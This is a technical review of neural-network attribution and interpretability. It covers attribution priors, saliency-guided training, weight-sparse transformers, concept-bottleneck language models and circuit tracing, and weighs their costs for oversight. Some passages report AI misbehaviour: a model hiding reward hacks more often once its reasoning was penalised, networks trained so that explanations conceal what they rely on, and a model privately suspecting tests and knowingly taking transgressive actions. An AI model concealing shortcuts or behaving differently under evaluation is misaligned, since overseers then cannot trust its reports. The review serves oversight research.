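In their 2024 benchmark, Hesse and colleagues found that attributing the softmax output instead of the logit lowered the IDSDS of almost every method on ResNet-50 and VGG-16. The test somewhat favours logits because it is defined by falls in the logit. A patch that supports both the correct class and a close rival can have a large effect on the logit but hardly any on the probability, so a map of the probability should give that patch a low score. The result is a good reason to attribute logits when asking what raised a class's score, but it doesn't settle which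 quantity best explains why the network chose that class over another.

Logits are also easier to tamper with than probabilities. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes a VGG-19 that was altered without changing its output probabilities. Grad-CAM maps of its logits kept highlighting the upper left corner of the image instead of a soccer ball, while maps of its probabilities did not change. The alteration was deliberate, so it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such extreme shifts.

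Attributing the difference between two logits avoids both the shift and the squashing effect of softmax. In the example, subtracting the second class's scores from the first's gives (2, −1) for both heads, which sums to the logit difference of 1. The user has to choose a second class to compare against, which is natural for questions like "why this breed of dog and not that one?" but less natural when there are a thousand alternatives.

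The same applies to language models, because they use softmax to compute next-token probabilities. Adding one vector to every column of the unembedding matrix leaves all predictions unchanged but alters every component's direct logit attribution (DLA). The difference between two tokens' logits again stays the same.

### Right for the right reasons

All the methods so far change the network and leave the explanation to follow. Training can also act on the explanation directly, by adding a penalty to the loss:

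average over the training data of [ L(F; x, y) + λ · Ω(A(F, x)) ]

Here A(F, x) is the attribution for input x, Ω turns it into a penalty, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Researchers call Ω an attribution prior. Depending on its form, it can discourage the use of certain inputs, favour sparse maps, or make a network rely more on shape or less on fine noise.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, gave an early version. An annotator marks inputs that should be irrelevant, with mᵢ = 1 for a marked input and 0 otherwise, and the penalty for each example is

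λ Σᵢ ( mᵢ · ∂/∂xᵢ Σₖ log pₖ )²

The penalty shrinks the slopes of irrelevant inputs rather than enlarging those of relevant ones, because a network can rely on an input and still have a small slope far from the boundary between classes. It uses log probabilities, so adding the same value to every logit does not affect it.

Their clearest experiment used handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but only 55% in the test, whereas the same network trained and tested on digits without squares reached 96% in the test. With a penalty on the squares, the network matched the test accuracy of the one trained on clean digits. This is good evidence that the penalty changed the network's behaviour, because randomizing the shade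 directly tests whether the network still depends on it.

A second dataset combined measurements of iris flowers with measurements from breast cancer tests, and either group helped to predict the label. Removing the iris measurements lowered an ordinary network's average accuracy from 92% to 81%. A network trained with a penalty on the iris measurements was almost equally accurate with and without them.

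The method may need few annotations. On an artificial task with two valid rules, annotating about 5% of the training images made the network switch from one rule to the other. Fifty annotated images, or 0.2%, were enough when every training batch included some of them.

Annotators often do not know which inputs to mark, so Ross and colleagues also tried a version without annotations. They trained a network, marked the inputs with the largest slopes, and trained another network to avoid them. Repeating this produces several networks that reach their answers in different ways, and an expert can choose among them. On the digits with grey squares, one repetition recovered the normal accuracy, but by the last repetition some networks had begun to use the squares again. All the networks in these experiments had only two small hidden layers.

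### Attribution priors on bias-free networks

Penalties on slopes inherit the saturation problem, and computing IG instead at every training step is expensive. Hesse and colleagues cite an experiment in which it made training thirty times slower. Expected Gradients, a cheaper alternative, picks random baselines x′ from the data and random points along the path to the input, and averages

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

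with α between 0 and 1. Each training step can use only a few samples, since errors partly cancel over many steps.

In a network without biases, Input×Gradient equals IG with a zero baseline, so one gradient evaluation is enough to compute IG. In 2021 Hesse and colleagues tested how useful this is on the medical data mentioned earlier, where a small network predicts survival from 118 attributes. They trained it on 200 random samples of 100 people each, with a prior that favoured sparse attributions, because sparse models tend to generalize better when data are scarce.

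The bias-free version predicted survival better than the other priors that needed one gradient evaluation. Expected Gradients needed about 32 samples per step to match it and did slightly better with more. In a separate timing test with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, training with Expected Gradients at 32 samples per step took about 130 times as long as training with the bias-free method, which would increase training time from several days to several months.

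Hesse and colleagues argue that more faithful attributions make a prior more effective, and the results fit this view. But the experiment measured predictions and did not test whether the final attributions were faithful, and the medical network was far smaller than the ResNet-50 in the timing test. Hesse and colleagues also warn that people who choose what a network may rely on can build their own biases into it, and they suggest ethical review for applications that affect the public.

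### Saliency-guided training

Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, developed a method that needs no annotations and penalizes the explanation only indirectly. At each training step, it computes the slopes for every input and replaces the k inputs with the smallest slopes. In images, random values take their place, and in text, each removed word becomes a copy of the last important word before it. The network then processes both the original x and the altered copy x̃, and training minimizes

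L(F(x), y) + λ · KL( F(x) ‖ F(x̃) )

where KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P log(P/Q) measures how far two lists of probabilities differ. To keep this term small, the network must give nearly the same answer without the inputs that its own gradient ranks lowest.

On film reviews, removing the words that the gradient ranked highest lowered the probability of the predicted class by 0.240 on average, compared with 0.200 after ordinary training. Keeping only those words lowered it by 0.013, compared with 0.042, so the words carried more of the information the network needed. Both measures barely improved on a fact-checking task. These text networks were LSTMs, an older design that reads one word at a time.

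The researchers also used ten synthetic time series datasets in which they knew which values were informative. The table shows the precision and recall of IG for four designs, minus the scores of a random ranking. Higher values are better.

| Network | Precision, ordinary | Precision, guided | Recall, ordinary | Recall, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −0.083 | −0.024 | 0.062 | 0.121 |
| LSTM with attention to inputs | 0.188 | 0.245 | 0.185 | 0.198 |
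| Convolutional | 0.233 | 0.291 | 0.191 | 0.210 |
| Transformer | 0.061 | 0.044 | 0.182 | 0.176 |

Guided training mostly worsened the results for the transformer, the design closest to current language models. Across six attribution methods and the two measures, it improved only three of twelve results, each by less than 0.01. It improved results for the other designs more consistently, and it also corrected the tendency of attributions in an ordinary LSTM to fall mainly on late time steps.

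Some of the improvement on text may come from the test's resemblance to guided training, which trains a network to answer without its lowest-ranked inputs. Ordinary training doesn't include such damaged inputs. For images, Ismail and colleagues limited their deletion test to handwritten digits, where the black that replaces deleted pixels is already the background colour. As pixels were deleted, accuracy fell faster for networks with guided training, with every method they tried.

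Guided training needs twice the memory because it stores both versions of each batch. On CIFAR-10 an epoch took 75 seconds instead of 24, and training took 124 epochs instead of 118, so the total time was about 3.3 times as long.

### Better-looking explanations, unchanged behaviour

An attribution method that is part of the training objective is no longer an independent check on the trained network. Training may lower the penalty either by making the network stop using an unwanted input or by changing the network's function so that the method no longer detects that the input is used.

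The softmax example contains such a case if the second activation is the unwanted one. Its score for the first class's logit is 0, so a penalty on that score would be zero. But deleting the activation raises the first class's probability from 0.73 to 0.88, because the activation affects the other logit. The penalty of Ross and colleagues would not be zero, since the slope of the summed log probabilities with respect to the activation is 0.46.

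Saturation can hide an input from that penalty too. Let s be an unwanted input that is always 0 or 1, and let a logit contain the term

ReLU(2s − ½) − ReLU(2s − 1½)

This term is 0 when s = 0 and 1 when s = 1, so the unwanted input has its full effect. The slope is 0 at both values, so any penalty on slopes at the training examples is also 0. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline would give s a score of 1, revealing the effect that the penalty misses.

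A bias-free network can do the same if some other input c is always 1. The term becomes ReLU(2s − ½c) − ReLU(2s − 1½c). At s = 1 and c = 1, both Input×Gradient and IG with a zero baseline attribute the whole output to c and none to s, although setting s to 0 still removes the whole output. Expected Gradients would attribute some of the output to s, because its baselines include real examples with s = 0. The less computationally demanding prior is exact for its own baseline, but it is not guaranteed to catch every unwanted influence.

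Saliency-guided training partly protects against this by comparing the network's outputs on real and altered inputs. If the gradient wrongly ranks an important feature low, replacing that feature changes the output and raises the loss. The network may then learn to ignore the feature, which makes the explanation more accurate but could discard useful evidence.

Networks can also be trained deliberately to give misleading explanations. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes a related result from Google's safety card for its Gemini 4 Argon model. In a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning, the share of reward hacks (shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task properly) that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

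A developer who trains on attributions therefore needs evidence, besides a low penalty, that the network has stopped using the penalized inputs. Randomizing the grey squares provided this evidence for the digit classifier, because a network that still used them would have done poorly on the test, whatever its gradients. Such evidence is harder to get when nobody knows which shortcut to randomize, or when the network can get the same information from inputs the annotator did not mark.

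## Language models built with sparse or labelled parts

An ordinary language model is dense, meaning that almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron can read from and write to every number in the residual stream. Removing layer normalization can allow a neuron's direct contribution to a logit to be calculated exactly, but the neuron may still serve several purposes.

SoLU was meant to reduce superposition, in which features share neurons. Suppose that French text adds (1, 0) to the values of two neurons, Python loops add (0, 1) and legal terms add (1, 1). If the values are (1, 1), the text may contain either legal terms or both French and a Python loop. An attribution of 1 to each neuron is correct in both cases but does not distinguish them. The overlap causes the network few errors if French and Python loops rarely appear together.

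The legal feature also shows the opposite problem, since no single neuron represents it. In a large model, a feature may be spread over hundreds of neurons, each with a small score, and removing one changes what later layers compute from the others. Researchers can try to recover the features after training, but one attempt needed circuits of thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain behaviour. Two recent designs are meant to prevent the problem during training, one by removing most of the connections and the other by giving the model labelled concepts to compute with.

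### Holding most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained GPT-2-style models at OpenAI on Python code. In their sparsest models, only about 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero. After every training step, they keep the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They still update every weight, so a weight set to zero can become nonzero again. Training starts with a dense model, and the number of nonzero weights usually falls to the target over the first half of the run.

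With so few connections, a model can't easily spread one concept over many neurons. The models also keep only about a quarter of their activations nonzero. They include a dense table that adjusts the logits based only on the latest token, so the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs of tokens.

To find out which parts of a model perform a particular task, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. They treated each neuron, attention channel, and read or write of a residual-stream number as a node, and each nonzero weight between two nodes as an edge. A pruning algorithm then learned an on-off switch for every node by minimizing

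task loss + k × (number of nodes left on)

where k sets the penalty on size. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value over the training data, a procedure called mean ablation. The aim is the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the correct answer.

At equal loss on the training distribution, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's. Gao and colleagues also removed the circuits while leaving everything else in place, and performance on the tasks collapsed. The comparison counts neurons and weights, which suits a sparse model but would miss a compact circuit that a dense model might have in other directions in its activations.

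### How one circuit closes a string

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works in two steps:

1. The first MLP layer computes two values at the opening quotation mark. A "quote detector" is positive for both kinds of mark, and a "quote type classifier" is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head in a later layer looks for tokens where the detector is high and copies the classifier's value from there. A positive value raises the logit of the double closing mark, and a negative value raises that of the single one.

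Suppose, for illustration, that the string has 10 tokens and the detector gives the opening mark an attention score of 5, while all other tokens score 0. The opening mark then receives e⁵/(e⁵ + 9) = 94% of the attention. If the classifier's value is 1 there and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs 0.94. Without the detector, attention would spread evenly and the output would be 0.1. An attribution method that holds attention weights fixed would credit the full 0.94 to the classifier and nothing to the detector, although both are necessary, because the detector directs attention to the opening mark and the classifier supplies the value there.

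The circuit's main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this task uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues found that only some of the nodes have exactly one meaning across the whole training distribution.

A circuit for counting brackets gave a stronger test because it predicted mistakes that the full model made. The model must close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens, and a second head applies a threshold. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give 0.05, which may fall below the threshold. The full model failed on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability. Unmatched brackets in a code comment also caused it to close a flat list with two brackets.

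These are the best cases, since Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day of a researcher's time on each, partly on removing leftover nodes by hand. They acknowledge that mean ablation is a lenient test. A stricter test would replace supposedly irrelevant nodes with values from other inputs, and in early attempts this was much harder to pass.

### Compute and bridges to dense models

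Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, in training and in use, as dense models of comparable ability. Part of the reason is that their nonzero weights are scattered, while hardware is faster at multiplying dense blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks and about 60 trillion otherwise. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues do not expect these models ever to match dense ones in efficiency.

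Widening a model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made it more capable and its circuits easier to interpret. However, keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remained unsolved.

They therefore also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one that was already trained. They trained a new sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between the two models' activations before each attention and MLP layer. Both are trained so that the translations are accurate and the output stays close to the dense model's when a calculation starts in one model and finishes in the other.

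In one test, the input contained a double quotation mark. The researchers changed the sparse model's value for quote type from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model treat a return statement as the start of a loop, had a weaker effect. Both tests used a four-layer dense model. The tests show that the translated direction influences the dense model, but not that the dense model uses the same circuit.

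### Explaining single weights

In a follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether individual weights are interpretable outside hand-picked tasks. They set one nonzero MLP weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote short rules for when each weight matters, such as "the previous token is a quotation mark".

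To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied and measured the share of the lost performance that came back, called the recovery. They then restored it only where the rule did not apply, which gives the inverse. The score is

min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

so a rule with a recovery of 0.9 and an inverse of 0.2 scores 0.8. A weight counted as interpretable if its best rule scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of the tokens. The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed on the text used to write the rules, and the share that passed reliably on ten new samples.

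| Model | Same text | New text, reliably |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model, simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model, simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense, general text | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models, from separate work by Drori, give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. In these models, sparsity led to a roughly sixfold increase in the share of nonzero weights with a reliable short rule. But even in OpenAI's model, 85% of nonzero weights had no such rule. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

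### Routing predictions through labelled concepts

In a concept bottleneck, one part of the network scores the input on a list of concepts named in advance, and a simple final step computes the answer from those scores. If that step is linear, each concept's contribution is its score times a weight. The main drawback, according to the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), is that the bottleneck may discard useful information that the chosen concepts do not cover. One remedy is to add an unlabelled channel.

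In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) applied concept bottlenecks to text classification and generation. By their own measurements, the classifiers were competitive with ordinary models and sometimes better. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) reports that protein sequence models with up to 3 billion parameters and more than 700 concepts had perplexity comparable to that of ordinary models. Both approaches depend on knowing which concepts to include, and the protein models also needed annotated training data.

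The largest example is Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model from the company Guide Labs. It fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64 instead of always generating text from left to right. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the company trained it on 1.35 trillion tokens and released it in February 2026.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company's technical report, describes how the model splits its final hidden state h, the list of numbers that the last layer produces for a token:

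h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of vectors for 33,732 labelled concepts, u is a similar sum for 101,196 unlabelled ones, and ε is the residual. An automated annotator supplied the labels by marking which concepts appear in each short passage of the training text. Because the last step is linear, every logit is the sum of a labelled part, an unlabelled part and a residual part. After the later stages of training, at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts contribute to each token.

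### What the exact sum guarantees

The three parts always add up to h because the residual is defined as h minus the other two, so they would do so even if the concept scores were random numbers. Removing a concept changes the logit by exactly its score if the residual stays fixed, but if the model recomputed the residual, the removed amount would reappear there. Whether the split is meaningful therefore depends on training. Guide Labs randomly dropped some of the residual so that the model could not rely on it, and for much of training also replaced some predicted concept scores with the annotated ones.

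The company measures success partly by the share of the logit's magnitude that passes through concepts, which was 87.6% for the base model and 89.3% after instruction tuning. This measure combines labelled and unlabelled concepts. For example, if labelled concepts contribute 3 and −1 to a logit, unlabelled ones contribute 2 in total and the residual contributes 0.5, the measure is (3 − 1 + 2)/4.5 = 89%, although the labelled concepts supply less than half of the logit.

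Some unlabelled concepts are easy to name once the model is trained. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) gives British spelling and broken Unicode characters as examples. However, the labels were meant to make naming concepts after training unnecessary.

Information can also leak into a labelled concept. The technical report gives the example of a "sports" score that also encodes gender. The attribution would correctly predict the effect of changing that score, but the score's name would mislead the user. A language model rated how well concept names matched the words the concepts promote, giving an average of 3.81 out of 5. A measure of overlap between the labelled and unlabelled parts, where lower is better, rose from 1.55 to 2.86 during instruction tuning. This measure detects only linear overlap, so it could miss some shared information.

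Guide Labs also tested whether the named directions influence the model's output. Injecting a concept's vector into the layers of the pretrained model raised a judge's score for the concept's presence from 0.03 to 1.07 out of 2, slightly above the 0.91 achieved by asking for the concept in the prompt. However, the score for writing quality fell to 0.97, compared with 1.59 for prompting. Further training that included such injections raised the concept score to 1.25 and the quality score to 1.06.

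Tracing a concept back to the prompt is still approximate. The transformer below the concepts is an ordinary one, and Guide Labs explains it with Integrated Gradients (IG), using the mask token as the baseline. The mask token is better than zero because it appeared often in training. But IG also evaluates blends of a mask and a word, which did not appear in training. The search for related training passages finds similar text, and the company does not claim that those passages caused the output.

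### Benchmark results

Guide Labs measured Steerling-8B's scores itself and took most of the others from published reports on the models. The table shows averages over seven tests for the base models and six for the instruction-tuned versions.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
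| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Guide Labs emphasizes that the other models used 2 to 16 times as much training compute, but after instruction tuning Steerling-8B is still about 20 points behind the three strongest, including LLaDA, which is also a diffusion model. The concept design is one possible cause among others. Guide Labs attributes some early weaknesses to masking too much text late in training and using too little mathematics and code, and further training partly corrected them.

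Comparing models that differ only in the concept design gives a better estimate of how much that design reduces performance. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), from Guide Labs, compared such pairs at three sizes and found a small reduction that was roughly the same at each size. These concept models had no residual. In a later test on a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, however, removing the residual lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, from about 36% to 31%, so the company kept it. The later model relied more on the residual because it stored its unlabelled concepts in a compressed form, which may explain the difference.

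The technical report also fits trends to smaller models with and without concepts, and concludes that the performance penalty from using concepts does not grow with scale. The trend for concept models predicted Steerling-8B's loss fairly well, giving 2.61 when the actual loss was 2.72. Measuring the penalty at that size would require an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model with the same training, which the comparison does not include.

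### What each design leaves approximate

| | Weight-sparse transformers | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Which weights are zero, so which parts have no direct connection | Each concept's share of a logit, with the residual fixed |
| Approximate | What a node means, and whether a circuit is complete | What a concept encodes, and how the prompt activated it |
| Reported cost | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | Small constant penalty in matched smaller models |
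| Largest scale shown | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 8 billion parameters |

The B-cos language models discussed earlier instead split the output exactly into contributions from input words, and the largest had about 125 million parameters. Steerling-8B is far larger, but its concepts explain only the last step of the calculation. If it closed a string correctly, its attribution might list a concept such as Python code without showing how the model matched the opening quotation mark. The sparse circuit shows how the marks are matched, but such circuits have so far been found only for simple tasks in small models.

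## What adoption would cost and what oversight would gain

The table sets out what each design choice cost and what it improved. Points are percentage points of accuracy.

| Design choice | Measured cost | Largest model tested | Conversion of a finished model | What improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No batch normalization | 0.3 points, or 1.8 after fine-tuning | ResNet-50, VGG-16 | Not tested | Faithfulness |
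| No biases | 0.2 to 2.3 points | ResNet-50, VGG-16 | Yes, with retraining | Exactness, some faithfulness |
| No layer normalization | Loss up by 0.03 to 0.10 | GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) | Yes | Exactness of direct logit attribution (DLA) |
| Dynamic Tanh | Loss within 0.01 | 70 billion parameters | Not tested | Nothing shown |
| Softplus | 0 to 3 points | Small convolutional network | Not tested | Stability |
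| SoLU | Equal to a model 0.95 to 1.05 times the size | 50 billion parameters | Not tested | Readable neurons |
| Small patches (BagNet) | 8.6 to 11.9 points | Variant of ResNet-50 | Not tested | Faithfulness, exactness between patches |
| B-cos layers | Up to 3.6 points on images and 4.2 on text | ViT-L, BERT-sized text models | Yes | Localization, some faithfulness |
| Adversarial training | 0 to 25 points, 2 to 41 times the training compute | ResNet-50 | By fine-tuning, for a related penalty | Sparsity; stability and faithfulness mixed |
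| Binary cross-entropy | Up to 1.2 points | ResNet-50, vision transformers | Yes, last layer only | Localization |
| Weight sparsity | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | No, but bridges to a dense model | Smaller circuits |
| Labelled concepts | Small in matched models | 8 billion parameters | Not tested | Exactness of the last step |

Dynamic Tanh and SoLU, the two changes tried on the largest models, have shown the least benefit for attribution. BagNet and weight sparsity had some of the largest effects but are far less practical to adopt. Binary cross-entropy is easy to adopt and raised localization scores by tens of points, but two classification heads with identical predictions can differ by as much.

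### Accuracy against attribution quality

Hesse and colleagues compared the accuracy of each of their ImageNet networks with the best in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS) that any attribution method reached on it, and found that more accurate networks tended to have lower scores. BagNet-33 is at one end, with an accuracy of 64.2% and a score of 0.797. ViT-B/16 is at the other, with an accuracy of 81.4% and a score of 0.137 in You's rerun of the test.

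Some ways of raising accuracy reduce attribution quality more than others. Deepening a ResNet from 50 to 152 layers raises accuracy by 2.2 points, and widening the 50-layer version raises it by 2.35. Hesse and colleagues found that depth lowers the IDSDS more than width does for the same gain in accuracy. An engineer who needs about 78% accuracy and cares about attributions should therefore widen the network first.

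Grad-CAM and a close variant tended to perform best on networks with high scores, while Integrated Gradients (IG) with a random baseline performed best on those with low scores. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the last layer may be enough to explain a simple network, but that a complicated one requires a method that accounts for every layer.

The plot doesn't prove that faithful attributions require giving up accuracy. It covers about a dozen networks, nearly all designed for accuracy alone. Part of the trend may also come from the test itself, because it gives higher scores to networks that treat patches separately, and combining evidence from distant parts of an image is one way to become more accurate. The test works by deleting image patches, so it provides no direct evidence about language models.

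### Whether small costs stay small

Few of the experiments in the table involve models above a few billion parameters. Baroni and colleagues measured the effect of removing layer normalization at four model sizes. The table shows how much higher the loss was without layer normalization than in the best model that kept it. How this difference changed with model size depended on the text.

| Model | OpenWebText | Unfiltered Pile |
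|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.067 | 0.040 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.025 | 0.142 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.014 | 0.218 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.025 | 127.8 |

On OpenWebText, the fine-tuning text, the larger models lost less performance than the smallest one, but on the unfiltered Pile the drop grew with each increase in model size. The number of fine-tuning steps rose only from 300 to 800 while the models grew twelvefold, and Baroni and colleagues take this as a sign that removal is feasible in larger models. That is fair evidence about how much training a conversion takes, but the Pile results are a reason to worry about how the converted model would behave on unusual text.

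A rise in loss is easier to judge as the extra compute needed to undo it. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the formula

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For their 70-billion-parameter model, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the last two terms are 0.083 and 0.163, and the predicted loss is 1.94. Suppose that a design change adds 0.03, as removing layer normalization did in GPT-2 XL on the filtered Pile. If the developer multiplies both N and D by k to make up for it, k must satisfy

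0.083/k^0.34 + 0.163/k^0.28 = 0.247 − 0.03

which gives k = 1.54. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so it rises by a factor of 1.54², or about 2.4. The larger model also needs about 54% more compute for every token it processes afterwards.

The same calculation for other cases gives these multiples of the original training compute:

| Added loss | 1.5 billion parameters, 30 billion tokens | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens |
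|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 0.03 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 32 |

A fixed rise in loss takes more compute to offset as models improve, because scaling can remove less of the remaining loss. Even a difference of 0.01, which looks like a tie in most comparisons, takes 30% more compute to offset at the larger size. The compute needed also grows quickly when changes are combined. If three changes each added 0.03 to the loss and the increases simply summed, the larger model would need about 21 times the compute to offset them.

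These figures depend on strong assumptions. The formula comes from one family of models and one mixture of text, and GPT-2's loss was measured on different text with a different vocabulary, so it is not strictly in the same units. The calculation also assumes that enough additional text of the same quality exists and that the penalty stays at 0.03 however large the model becomes. If the penalty shrank in proportion to the last two terms, the factor would stay at about 1.3. Nobody can tell from GPT-2 alone which is closer to the truth. The labelled-concept models are more encouraging because their penalty did not grow with size, but even a constant penalty in loss means that the compute factor rises as models grow.

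It is also unclear whether the penalties of combined changes add up. Verma's failed training runs show that two changes, Dynamic Tanh and a gated activation function, can interact badly. B-cos networks combine several changes, yet some of these networks lose very little accuracy.

### Fitting tools to a finished model

The rival strategy is to train the model for performance alone and build better tools to explain it afterwards. At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed the best-known example in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of a language model's MLP layers using features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features have a recognizable meaning, such as "say a word starting with D".

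To explain one output, they replace the MLPs with the transcoder, add back whatever it failed to reproduce as "error nodes", and freeze the attention weights and normalization scales at their values for that prompt. The output then matches the original model's exactly. The contribution of one feature to a later one is

activation of the earlier feature × weight connecting the two

and each feature's input is the sum of these contributions. The result is an attribution graph, running from the words of the prompt to the predicted token. A pruning step removes about 90% of the nodes while reducing the share of behaviour explained by about 20%.

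As in Steerling-8B, the sum is exact because an error term absorbs whatever is missing, so the size of that term matters. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5% with 10 million features on an 18-layer model, and 21.7% with 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. When the researchers ran the 18-layer model on the transcoder without error nodes, its top prediction matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. This was a fairly hard test because they had chosen prompts that the original model answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

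Ameisen and colleagues also checked whether the graphs predict the effects of interventions. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching off the first feature. When they disturbed the activations, the predicted and actual changes pointed in similar directions one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the errors grew over the following layers.

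For some prompts, the method cannot fully explain the model's response. When asked which of three options was the year World War II ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose B, and the graph traced the answer to a feature for text following "(B)". The graph did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, because that step happened in the attention weights, which the method freezes. The model also refused a request to write malware that was disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, but the researchers could not trace why, because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

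The tools have nonetheless been applied to larger models than most of the redesigns have. The open-source library *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) produces the same kind of graph and has been tried on models of up to 14 billion parameters. Developers can use it without making their models less capable.

The two strategies can also complement each other. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their graphs badly mispredict the size of changes because they leave out the normalization denominators. A model without layer normalization would have no such denominators. Removing them may not help much, though, since removing normalization did not improve attribution patching.

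### What laboratories do now

Published safety assessments show developers following the second strategy. Anthropic tried attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features as practical tools in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. In its April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, it monitored internal activations across large numbers of training transcripts and studied the features active during destructive actions. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of that work, researchers used gradient attributions to find which features had a causal effect.

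This work can reveal things that a model's text does not. *Section 4a*, from the same set of summaries, gives evidence from the model's internals that, in about 29% of audit transcripts, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports interpretability analyses indicating that Mythos 5 is aware, while taking some reckless actions, that they are transgressive. Both findings depend on what an internal feature means, which an exact score for that feature's effect on a logit would not establish.

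Most researchers who have built redesigned models, including Heimersheim as well as Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, have been cautious about getting them adopted. Baroni and colleagues work on finished models because they expect the best language models to keep using normalization in training. Guide Labs argues the opposite and has built its business on interpretable models.

Laboratories have little incentive to change their models to improve attribution. A laboratory that adopts a costly design pays for the compute and risks falling behind its competitors, while much of the benefit goes to auditors and the public. Regulation does little to change this. The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organizations deploying them to interpret the output, but it prescribes neither an architecture nor a minimum score for faithfulness, so a developer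 can try to comply by adding a post-hoc heatmap. A buyer who wanted to reward better design could ask for test results from the system being sold, such as how well its attributions predict the effect of deleting inputs.

### What an accurate attribution can still miss

In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved that, for moderately rich model classes such as neural networks, any complete and linear attribution method can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. A method is complete if its attributions add up correctly, and linear if the attribution for the sum of two models is the sum of their attributions. IG and SHAP are both complete and linear.

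A one-input example shows how this happens. Consider

f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 4·ReLU(x − ½)

at x = 1. Both functions are 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so IG with a zero baseline gives the input a score of 1 in both cases. But f rises if x increases further, and g falls. If the output were a credit score and x something the applicant could change, the same attribution would go with opposite advice.

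Removing biases from the network rules out this particular example, because the function g needs a bias to place its bend at x = ½. In a bias-free ReLU network, IG with a zero baseline equals the input times the slope, so for a positive input the sign of the score shows whether a sufficiently small increase in that input would raise or lower the output. Larger changes can still switch ReLUs on or off and reverse the effect, so removing biases reduces the problem but doesn't solve it.

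Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first defining what one wants to know about a model. Running the model many times on suitably altered inputs can then work better than a complicated attribution method.

Redundant features create a separate obstacle. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no complete ranking of features can be both faithful and stable when features are collinear, meaning that they carry nearly the same information. Suppose that two words in a text always appear together. One training run may produce a model that relies on the first word, while another produces a model that relies on the second. A faithful ranking would have to change between the two models, so it would not be stable. Averaging attributions over several models gives a more stable ranking, but it describes the group rather than the model in use.

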